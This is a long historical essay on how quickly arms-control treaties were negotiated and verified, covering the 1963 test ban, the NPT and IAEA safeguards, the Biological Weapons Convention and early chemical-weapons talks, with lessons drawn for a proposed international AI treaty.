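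Harriman then handed over the draft of August 1962. The Soviet side objected to its clauses on peaceful nuclear explosions and withdrawal. On 17 July the Americans gave up the clause permitting peaceful explosions in return for keeping one on withdrawal, though its wording took longer to settle. The other obstacle was Khrushchev's wish for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. On the evening of 17 July Harriman still expected "some long arguments" about it, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Andrei Gromyko, now the Soviet foreign minister, eventually agreed to leave the pact to the closing communiqué. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

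### Why the last stage took ten days

The main reason is that a limited ban avoided the dispute over inspections, which had stalled the talks since 1958. The ban left out underground tests, so neither side needed to send inspectors into the other's territory. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. American acoustic sensors, for example, had picked up the Soviet explosion of 1 September 1961 almost as soon as it happened.

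Having a draft ready also mattered. Goodby recalled that he and Pickering had written it and that the Soviet Union accepted it with only "very minor changes". The diplomats in Moscow were editing a text that had been available for almost a year.

It also helped that few people had to agree. Three states took part, but in practice the United States and the Soviet Union decided. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* shows that Hailsham had instructions to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on a limited ban. Khrushchev attended in person and could change Soviet policy on the spot. The Soviet draft had named France as an original party, which could have delayed the agreement, but Khrushchev dropped this when Harriman and Hailsham objected. The drawback was that France and China stayed out of the treaty and went on testing in the atmosphere, France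 until 1974 and China until 1980.

Ratification was also quick. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. The whole process took just under five years from the start of formal talks in October 1958. Verification added no further delay because the sensors were already running. The IAEA, by comparison, took at least seven years to reach its first inspection.

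An AI agreement could take the same shortcut only if it limited something that rivals can see from abroad. They may be able to see large data centres, but probably not what the chips inside are doing, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft relies on inspectors.

### How much the missile crisis explains

The Cuban missile crisis plausibly led to the test ban. It frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they began corresponding about a ban almost at once. Goodby thought there was "clearly a lot" to the idea that coming so close to nuclear war made them want to act, and the JFK Library likewise says that both men realised how close they had come.

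The timing of the treaty is harder to explain. The United States and Britain had offered a limited ban without inspection in 1961 and again in August 1962, so a treaty became possible when Khrushchev changed his position. But he kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963, more than six months after the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis did lead him to offer inspections again, but only as many as he had offered in 1960, and he withdrew that offer in July.

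The Soviet Union's quarrel with China fits the timing better. The quarrel was reaching a crisis that summer, and Chinese and Soviet delegations were holding bitter talks in Moscow while Harriman was there. On 18 July Harriman cabled that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was this struggle. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign so that China would be alone in refusing, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. At a reception a few days later, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would allow Moscow to call China to account when China tested its first bomb.

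Kennedy was himself worried about a Chinese bomb, and told Harriman to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and said that China would be "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that he was desperate to stop China from getting them, though he could still have wanted to embarrass its leaders. Much of the evidence for Khrushchev's motives is American guesswork, and Burr and Montford reproduce a CIA briefing that lists détente in Europe and savings on defence as Soviet motives alongside China.

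The Soviet government also feared a West German bomb. It disliked an American plan for NATO allies to share a fleet of nuclear-armed ships, because the plan might bring West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. Joining a test ban would make it harder for West Germany to develop its own bomb. But State Department analysts had already suggested in 1958 that Moscow saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons without giving up much itself. Because the motive was that old, it may explain why Khrushchev wanted a ban, but it does little to explain why he accepted this one in July 1963.

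Another explanation, which gets less attention, is that both sides had just finished the heaviest round of testing in history. Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and it was hardly necessary to continue them. Both sides gave up less by stopping atmospheric tests in 1963 than they would have in 1961, especially since underground testing was still allowed.

The crisis probably made both leaders want some agreement and opened the private correspondence that led to the Moscow talks. This roughly fits the theory of ripeness, which holds that parties negotiate seriously once the conflict hurts them and they can see a way out. China and the failure of the inspection talks better explain why Khrushchev settled for the limited version that summer. If so, the crisis hastened a treaty whose text already existed and which required neither side to give up much. It did not resolve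 the inspection dispute that had blocked a stronger treaty.

### What the quick agreement left out

Richards and Zavales calculate that six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, about one a week. They conclude that the treaty does not seem to have constrained the superpowers' weapons development. This was partly deliberate, since Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

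The treaty did greatly reduce fallout, which was its most direct purpose. Kimball and Boese find that this success unexpectedly removed much of the public pressure for a full ban, because fallout was the part of the arms race that people could see and feared for their own health.

The later history of seismology supports the argument that the 1963 treaty delayed a full test ban by reducing public pressure for one. By the late 1960s, scientists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, without the worldwide network that the experts had designed. This removed the main technical objection to a full ban, but negotiators did not complete one until 1996. The loss of pressure cannot explain the whole delay, because weapons designers and generals would have resisted a full ban however worried the public was. Still, it suggests that a quick agreement on the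 most visible harms of AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, could satisfy voters while the development of more capable models went on much as before.

### Chernobyl and the notification convention

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 led to an agreement even faster. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for two international agreements, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries that suffer them. Experts from 62 states drafted both in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted the notification convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force on 27 October.

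So many states took part that a small number of negotiators cannot have made the difference. But the experts did have an existing agency to bring them together and material to work from. The IAEA later published the two conventions together with working drafts and a set of guidelines on mutual emergency assistance.

More important, the convention required very little of its members. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* describes a system for reporting accidents that might spread dangerous amounts of radioactive material into another country. States that joined did not have to close reactors, redesign them or admit inspectors. Every government could also expect to benefit from a neighbour's warning. The convention now has 136 parties.

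The nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to tell other governments about serious incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone attack another country's power grid. States might agree to that within months of a disaster if officials already had a draft. The duty would not restrict which models a company or government could train.

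## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection agreements

The limited test ban needed no inspectors, but a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons is harder to check because a country can secretly take plutonium from a reactor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore relied on IAEA inspections but left their terms to separate agreements. Governments wrote the treaty in about three years. The most important inspection agreement, covering seven European countries, took effect more than eight years later.

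### From the Irish resolution to the rival drafts

Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, regularly raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* lists three resolutions that he steered through the General Assembly, in 1959, 1960 and 1961. *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a diplomat's report to Dublin, describes the Irish draft of the 1961 resolution. Nuclear powers would promise not to give the weapons to other states, which would promise not to make or accept them. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the resolution, and they began private talks in 1962.

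The talks stalled over the multilateral force, an American plan for a shared NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships. The Soviet government saw the plan as a step towards a West German bomb. Soviet diplomats soon ruled out any treaty that permitted the force, according to a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which led the American side of the talks. West Germany would not promise to forgo nuclear weapons until the force existed.

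American officials had hoped that NATO would approve the force by the end of 1964. By the spring of 1965 it still had not, and William Foster, the agency's director, warned that a decision might take another 18 months to two years. The United States could end up with neither the force nor the treaty. Britain had prepared a draft treaty to ban transfers of nuclear weapons to groups of states. American diplomats persuaded the British not to present it, and on 17 August 1965 the United States put forward its own draft at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet Union presented a rival draft to the General Assembly on 24 September.

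The American and Soviet drafts differed mainly in a few words about who could receive nuclear weapons. The American draft prohibited their transfer "into the national control" of a state that had none. This would have allowed a joint NATO fleet, because no single nation would control it. The Soviet draft also banned transfers to groups of states and to military units under an alliance's command. That would have prohibited the fleet, and possibly some existing arrangements under which allied troops trained to use American warheads.

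### How the deadlock ended

The allies had never agreed on the multilateral force, and by the summer of 1966 Foster's agency considered it finished. When senior American officials discussed a new draft treaty, none still thought it essential to protect the force. But they wanted to keep stationing American warheads in allied countries and consulting allies about their use. Members of the Soviet delegation had already said privately that they would not insist on banning these practices.

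Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, met Gromyko in September and October. Gromyko proposed that the treaty state only what it prohibited. By December the negotiators had tentatively agreed that nuclear powers would not transfer the weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This wording ruled out a jointly owned fleet without mentioning it, which suited President Johnson because he did not want to renounce the plan in public. The wording did not affect warheads in West Germany that stayed under American control.

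The United States and the Soviet Union had disagreed for about four years over a proposed NATO nuclear force, and they settled the core of the treaty about three months after they began talks that excluded it. Foster had urged officials to stop putting the force ahead of the treaty, but the force failed mainly because the NATO allies did not want it enough. More negotiating time would probably have achieved little while the United States was still committed to the force. A pause in AI development would also give negotiators more time, but it would probably achieve little if either government were pursuing a policy that the other could not accept.

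The United States had not consulted its allies on the wording, and Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, publicly attacked Foster over it. After several months of talks, American officials wrote down their interpretation for the allies, under which NATO could continue its existing practices and a future federal European state could inherit the nuclear weapons of one of its members. Foster gave the interpretation to the chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, in April 1967 and did not ask him to comment. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, an open Soviet objection would have wrecked the treaty, but Roshchin said only that unilateral interpretations would not bind his government.

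On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts, without an article on inspection. Agreeing on one took them almost five more months. Euratom already inspected the plants of its Western European members, and those members wanted its inspections to count under the treaty. The Soviet government replied that this amounted to allies inspecting each other. Many states also thought it unfair that the nuclear powers would not have to accept any inspectors. President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union refused to allow inspection on its own territory.

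The compromise allowed states to make agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group. Euratom could therefore negotiate for its members, and negotiators put off deciding how far the IAEA would rely on Euratom's inspectors. The Soviet Union accepted the American wording in January 1968, and the two governments presented a complete draft on 18 January.

### The bargain and the 25-year limit

States without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty recognised their right to develop nuclear energy and to share in the technology. The nuclear powers also offered to share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for large construction projects. All parties promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

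Many of these states had wanted more. In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva conference declared that a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons should come with, or lead to, real steps to halt the arms race. IDSA's *NPT@50*, an Indian research institute's account of why India rejected the treaty, explains that the nuclear powers wanted to limit other states while avoiding commitments on their own arsenals. Both superpowers voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for a balance of obligations, but they refused to tie the treaty to any particular disarmament measure, such as the halt to their production of bomb material that India wanted.

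Critics of the American and Soviet drafts of 1965 won a concession on the treaty's duration. Both drafts would have made the treaty permanent. Italy suggested a limit of 15 or 20 years, and West Germany and Japan also objected to a permanent commitment. The United States then proposed a conference 25 years after entry into force to decide whether the treaty should continue. The Soviet Union accepted this but removed a clause that would have given each state an explicit right to leave after the conference. The time limit made it easier for hesitant governments to join, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

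The last stage moved fast because the superpowers wanted to finish before August 1968, when states without nuclear weapons planned to hold their own conference and might have demanded major changes. Johnson also wanted the Senate to vote before the American election campaign. According to the United Nations record, more than seventy delegations took part in the General Assembly committee's debate on the draft, which lasted nearly five weeks. In mid-May American and Soviet diplomats counted only 60 to 80 supporters, so they accepted small amendments, mainly to win over Latin American governments. The Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and 62 countries signed it on 1 July.

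The treaty would enter into force once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states had ratified it. Italy and West Germany wanted to require countries with advanced nuclear industries to ratify it first, which would have let a few hesitant governments delay everyone else. The superpowers refused, but the Soviet Union informally applied a similar condition. Roshchin told Foster that his government would not complete its ratification until West Germany had ratified. It relaxed this condition only in November 1969, four days before West Germany signed. The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970.

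### Writing the model inspection agreement

The IAEA already had inspection rules, but they applied to particular plants or shipments of nuclear material. The new treaty covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, so the agency needed a different system. It also needed a standard text, because it could not negotiate a new agreement from the beginning with each of dozens of governments.

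In April 1970 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board set up a Safeguards Committee to write a model inspection agreement. About 50 states took part, and the committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, according to Vestergaard's *The History of the Starting Point* (2016). Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a collection of negotiators' recollections, describes how the states' interests differed. Many that had already ratified the treaty had little nuclear industry and wanted to finish quickly. Industrial countries such as West Germany, which Ungerer represented, had signed but were withholding ratification until satisfied with the terms. Industrial countries outside Euratom wanted to be sure its members would not get better treatment. States that had not joined the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it.

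Withholding ratification gave the industrial states a strong position, because the treaty would have been worth much less without them. They obtained several limits on the inspectors:

- Inspectors would normally visit only certain points in a plant, which the state and the IAEA would choose together.
- The agreement capped the amount of routine inspection.
- A state could still refuse an individual inspector.
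- Each state would keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA would mainly check those.

Ten months was quick for such a detailed text. The committee had an experienced secretariat and a deadline set by the treaty. States that had joined at the outset had to begin talks with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and bring their agreements into effect within another 18 months, by March 1972. But the hurry left some disagreements unresolved. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, recalled that delegates had sometimes agreed to a passage without agreeing on what it meant. They left much of the detail to later arrangements with each country.

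According to the IAEA's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), 63 states without nuclear weapons had ratified the treaty by March 1971, and each needed an inspection agreement. Finland's was the first to take effect, in February 1972.

### Why the European states took until 1977

Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany had signed the treaty by the end of 1969, but they said they would ratify it only after Euratom had a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. According to Fischer's *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, talks began in November 1971 and produced a text in July 1972, after seven rounds. The five countries signed the agreement on 5 April 1973, together with Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined the European Community. It covered more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons.

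The text settled how Euratom and the IAEA would divide inspections, a question the treaty's negotiators had put off. Euratom's inspectors would do most of the inspection work, and the IAEA would check it by attending some of their inspections and testing duplicates of some of their samples.

The agreement then took almost four years to enter into force. National parliaments had to approve it, and Euratom had to amend its inspection regulations. The new regulation came into force in January 1977, according to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Giving Guidelines to the Commission for the Negotiation* (1977), and the agreement followed in February. Negotiating the text had taken only eight months of the seven years since the treaty entered into force. Technical preparation was not the main obstacle either, since officials had already drawn up inspection plans for several plants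 by 1973.

Euratom, which had been inspecting the plants for more than a decade, continued to do so in the meantime. Only the outside check that the Soviet Union had demanded was missing. AI data centres have no comparable inspectorate, so a similar delay would leave rival powers to rely almost entirely on their own intelligence services.

### How long other states took

When the Europeans signed their inspection agreement in April 1973, the treaty was in force for 78 countries and the IAEA had negotiated 40 other agreements under it, so a large share of members still had none. The deadline for the original parties had passed a year earlier, but the treaty set no specific penalty for missing it. Iran's agreement entered into force in May 1974, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring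 an agreement into force until 1992.

The United States was slow as well. In November 1977 it signed the agreement that carried out Johnson's offer. The agreement took effect in December 1980, 13 years after the offer. These dates appear in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. This delay mattered less because the United States was already known to have nuclear weapons.

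| Event | Date | Time since the first American draft |
|---|---|---|
| Private agreement on the core articles | December 1966 | 1 year 4 months |
| Identical drafts, without an inspection article | 24 August 1967 | 2 years |
| Signature | 1 July 1968 | 2 years 10 months |
| Entry into force | 5 March 1970 | 4 years 6 months |
| Committee finishes the model inspection agreement | March 1971 | 5 years 7 months |
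| Finland's agreement takes effect | February 1972 | 6 years 5 months |
| Euratom's agreement takes effect | February 1977 | 11 years 6 months |

Getting from formal talks to working verification therefore took about six and a half years for the quickest country and eleven and a half for the European states that mattered most to the Soviet Union. Even these figures understate how long effective verification took, because the IAEA concentrated on the material that a state declared under the model agreement, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its agreement was in force. After that programme was discovered, the IAEA sought further legal powers to look for undeclared activities, and in 1997 its board approved a model protocol with these powers. States then had to accept the protocol one by one.

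Scher and colleagues' AI draft also leaves much of its technical content for later. A country with many data centres could therefore sign it, withhold ratification and bargain for weaker inspection, as West Germany and its neighbours did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the inspection terms into the treaty, but countries would then take longer to sign it.

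### China and France outside the treaty

In 1968, China denounced the treaty as American and Soviet collusion against China. France announced that it would not sign but would behave like the countries that did. Both joined only in 1992, 22 years after the treaty entered into force. If the treaty had required ratification by every nuclear power, it could not have entered into force until they joined.

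The treaty could work without China and France because its main limits fell on states that had no nuclear weapons. China and France already had them and would have been allowed to keep them as members. The danger was that they might help another country build a bomb. American intelligence suspected China of helping Pakistan do so in the early 1980s. France was more cooperative, and by 1977 it had agreed in principle to let the IAEA check nuclear material that the French government selected. The absence of India, Israel and Pakistan did more harm. The treaty was meant to restrain states like them, but they never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

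Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control is easier when fewer countries have to agree. During the Cold War, the two superpowers could write an agreement and others could follow. The United States and China might do the same for AI, and they could copy the rule that let the Non-Proliferation Treaty take effect without every major power.

How long an AI treaty could work without a major power depends on what it limits. A treaty that only banned members from passing advanced models or chips to other countries could probably work for years without one. A cap on frontier development would bind the leaders, so neither the United States nor China would have much reason to accept it while the other stayed out. The Soviet Union reasoned similarly when it delayed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of West Germany. Other countries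 could join later, but they could not wait 22 years, as France and China did with that treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. If so, the United States and China would have only that long to bring that developer's government into the treaty or cut off its supply of chips.

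## The Biological Weapons Convention: a quick ban without inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged its members to accept inspections but left the details for later. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not require inspections, and more than half a century later it still has no inspectors. Negotiators finished the text within six months of the Soviet Union agreeing to a separate ban on biological weapons.

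### Separating germs from gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession, and diplomats continued to treat them as one subject. Britain suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons in a 1968 working paper. *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018) traces the convention's article on helping a state endangered by a violation to that working paper. Britain presented a full draft at the Geneva disarmament conference on 10 July 1969. In September the Soviet Union and its allies put forward a rival draft covering both kinds of weapon.

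The Soviet representative argued that a ban on biological weapons alone might intensify the race in chemical ones. According to a U.S. Department of State history of the convention, the United States replied that armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and that many states kept them to deter an attack. Those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons seemed easier to ban, so the United States saw no reason to delay that ban until there was an agreement on chemical weapons.

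By then the United States was reviewing its own programme. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, had asked for the review in April 1969 and wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together. Documents summarised in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the Pentagon was late with its contribution. Even so, on 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all biological warfare, limited American work to defensive research and backed the aims of the British draft. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

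Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons either, but the talks made no progress in 1970. As late as February 1971, Soviet diplomats intended to press for a joint ban, according to a press headline listed in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*. On 30 March they presented a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called the change sudden, but it is uncertain why Moscow gave way.

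The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the conference, submitted identical drafts on 5 August. Twelve states presented the final text on 28 September, and the General Assembly commended it in December by 110 votes to none. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, two years and nine months after the British draft.

The convention took almost three more years to enter into force, for reasons that had little to do with biological weapons. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the convention back while senators and the administration argued over whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and tear gas, which American forces had used in Vietnam. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in December 1974, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975.

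### Why there were no inspectors

Leaving out inspection saved time in two ways. Negotiators did not have to decide how many visits to allow or who would make them, issues that had held up the test ban for five years. They could also avoid technical definitions. The convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but an inspector would have needed lists of organisms, limits on quantities and rules about which laboratories to declare. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), a professor of international law, notes that the convention's fifteen articles together are barely half as long as a single article of the later Chemical Weapons Convention.

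Members promised to consult each other about problems instead of accepting inspections. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, which might then investigate. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had led the negotiations, could each veto an investigation.

The convention was weaker than Britain's original draft, which would have banned the use of biological weapons as well as their possession and had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks automatically. In November 1971 a member of parliament asked whether the government would try to restore that provision. Joseph Godber, a Foreign Office minister, answered that the final text came directly from the Soviet draft of March, according to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record.

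A ban without inspection seemed acceptable for several reasons. The United States had already decided to give up its biological weapons whatever others did, and the army began destroying them at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, in July 1971. Military planners generally thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be of much use, and the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Inspection also looked very difficult, because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon.

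In a spring 1970 debate recorded by the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, one speaker quoted the Yugoslav representative's view that imperfect control was much less dangerous than leaving the weapons unbanned. The speaker suggested that even a 50 percent chance of detection might deter cheating. That is a reasonable argument for modest inspection, which the convention did not provide.

France refused to sign. Its representative told the General Assembly that the convention could be a first step towards "disarmament without control", according to CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology*. He added that it banned weapons nobody was likely to use, and that relying on national intelligence favoured the few states with good intelligence services. France passed its own law against biological weapons in 1972 but joined the convention only in 1984. China, which had taken no part in the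 talks, called the convention a "sham".

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons for decades, and it expanded the work after signing. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products. Biopreparat began work before the convention was in force, when the Soviet Union was bound only not to defeat the convention's purpose. Its scientists used new genetic engineering methods to try to make antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The military also kept its own laboratories.

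Ken Alibek (formerly Kanatjan Alibekov), a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later estimated that about 60,000 people had worked in the whole programme at its peak. He described factories that could produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime, and work to turn smallpox into a weapon. Other specialists dispute some of his claims, but not that the programme was enormous.

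The first strong sign that the Soviet Union was violating the convention was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter in 1980, but some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The dispute over the cause continued for more than a decade.

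The decisive evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described his work. The American and British governments protested in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The Soviets had cleaned up the sites and obstructed the visitors, but the experts still found equipment hard to explain as civilian, including chambers for testing explosive aerosols. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed that September to further visits but never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years.

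A defector exposed the programme about seventeen years after signature, and the government admitted it three years later. Inspectors might have been fooled too, since Biopreparat had a good cover story, but the 1991 visits suggest that even hampered inspectors would have made the deception harder to sustain. The Soviet Union would probably not have signed a treaty that let them in, so the realistic choice in 1971 was between a ban without inspection and no ban.

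### The attempt to add a protocol

Members began in 1986 by agreeing to a voluntary yearly exchange of information about their high-security laboratories and related research, but the response rate was only about 30 percent, according to a 1994 report by the Royal Society.

In September 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to on-site inspection. The group found that no measure would be enough alone, but that some would be useful in combination. In September 1994, three years after members asked for the study, a special conference set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group. Its mandate, reproduced in Dando and Whitby (2025), was to consider "possible verification measures" for inclusion, as appropriate,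 in a legally binding instrument.

The Ad Hoc Group worked from 1995 to 2001. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under this text, states would declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. Important disputes remained. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities. China, Iran and other countries wanted limits on the export controls that Western governments applied to biological equipment.

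On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said further drafting could not repair it. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defensive research and drug companies' commercial secrets. Since the group worked by consensus, the talks stopped. That autumn someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, but the attacks did not change the American position. In December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

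The American objection had some merit, because thousands of legitimate laboratories and factories could be put to illegal use and inspectors could visit only a few. But many governments, including American allies, thought the protocol was still worth having, and the United States offered no binding alternative. Negotiators had spent more than six years on the protocol, over twice as long as on the convention itself.

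### The present working group

Members next agreed to reopen the subject in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers seven topics, one of which is compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said it had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

The group has had nearly four years but has spent little of that time in formal meetings. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, counts 50 working days on substance before August 2026, with ten left. Delegates also held many informal consultations, but if negotiators of an AI agreement held formal meetings at that rate, a pause in AI development would give them little formal negotiating time.

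The draft report would set up two new bodies, one to review advances in science and another to help members use biology for peaceful purposes. A further working group, open to all members, would deal with verification. In August delegates were still arguing about what that group could discuss and whether any arrangements it considered could be legally binding, which the United States had questioned. Guthrie writes that most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions.

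Some of the hardest arguments were about trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls remained deeply contested. Countries that import biological equipment want to be able to challenge export refusals, while exporters want to keep the final say. The same dispute had hampered the protocol talks 25 years earlier.

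CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of August, but agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. Bencini warned that without a deal in December the process "risks imploding". The last session opened on 7 December 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News, in *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (2026), described a path towards stronger verification as still under discussion. If the group succeeds, it will send recommendations to a review conference in 2027, which could start another round of talks on verification but would not start inspections.

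### Signing first and verifying later

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both left inspection unfinished at signature, with very different results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set a deadline for inspection agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention required members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons but contained no provision for negotiating inspection of biological ones. It still has no working verification, 57 years after formal talks began.

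Adding inspection later was hard partly because the treaty was already in force. Governments that wanted inspectors had nothing left to withhold, since every member already had the treaty's benefits, while others could ask for something in return, such as looser export controls. More governments also had a veto. Two powers had settled most of the text in 1971, but the convention's working group needs consensus among its members, of which there were 189 by May 2025.

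The convention may still have done much good. Guthrie argues that biological weapons spread less widely than many commentators feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. A ban can shape what most governments consider acceptable even if one large power cheats. This is a serious argument for signing an imperfect AI treaty quickly, at least for uses of AI that most states do not much want.

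The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent for a cap on frontier AI. Governments gave up biological weapons easily because they put little value on them, while the United States and China both see advanced AI as a source of wealth and military power. And if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single secret project could cause the disaster their treaty is meant to prevent. Large computing clusters are easier to find than germ laboratories, but without inspectors other governments still could not tell what the chips were doing.

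Negotiators who wanted a quick signature could reduce the risk by writing the duty to accept inspectors, and a date for the first visits, into the main text. Scher and colleagues' draft partly does this by setting a 120-day deadline for registering chips. A stricter version would keep any pause in place until inspectors had made their first visits, so that no government could gain by prolonging the talks on access.

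## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a slow ban with inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention obliged its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which they did for another twenty years. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993, bans the weapons, requires states to destroy their stocks and provides for international inspectors to check compliance. Both treaties grew out of one item that the Geneva disarmament conference put on its agenda in August 1968, so comparing them is a good way to test whether negotiators can get a treaty quickly only by accepting a weak one.

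### Nineteen years of deadlock

Soviet and Western governments disagreed about inspection from the start. In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a treaty modelled on the biological convention, with no international inspectors, and Western governments rejected it. Japan suggested in 1974 that the ban begin with some chemicals and add others as methods of checking improved, and Britain offered a draft with on-site inspection in 1976. In *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, Kenyon, who later helped negotiate the treaty for Britain, counts about 60 working papers on the subject between 1972 and 1978, but the conference did not set up a group to negotiate.

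The two superpowers made more progress in private talks between 1976 and 1980. They agreed that the ban should cover all chemical weapons, that states should have ten years to destroy them, and that a state could refuse another's request to inspect it. The talks stopped in 1980 as relations worsened. In March of that year the Geneva conference created a working group on chemical weapons, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, but the group did not receive a mandate to write the treaty until 1984.

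On 18 April 1984 US Vice-President George Bush presented a complete draft of the convention. It would have opened government facilities to inspection on 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. Owners of private facilities could have refused, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The draft would therefore have exposed state-owned Soviet industry to inspection while exempting much of the American chemical industry. In 1986 the United States extended it to private firms that worked for a government.

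A 1984 Soviet publication, preserved by the Marxists Internet Archive, dismissed the draft as "the same old ploy". The accusation had some basis. In December 1987 the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the United States had offered inspection provisions confident that the Soviet Union would refuse them, and that these provisions had become central to the Soviet position.

The conference nevertheless built its "rolling text" around the American draft. Negotiators left agreed passages unmarked, put disputed ones in square brackets and recorded reservations in footnotes. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) wrote during the talks, credits this method with preserving what delegations had already agreed. Some drafting therefore continued during the deadlock.

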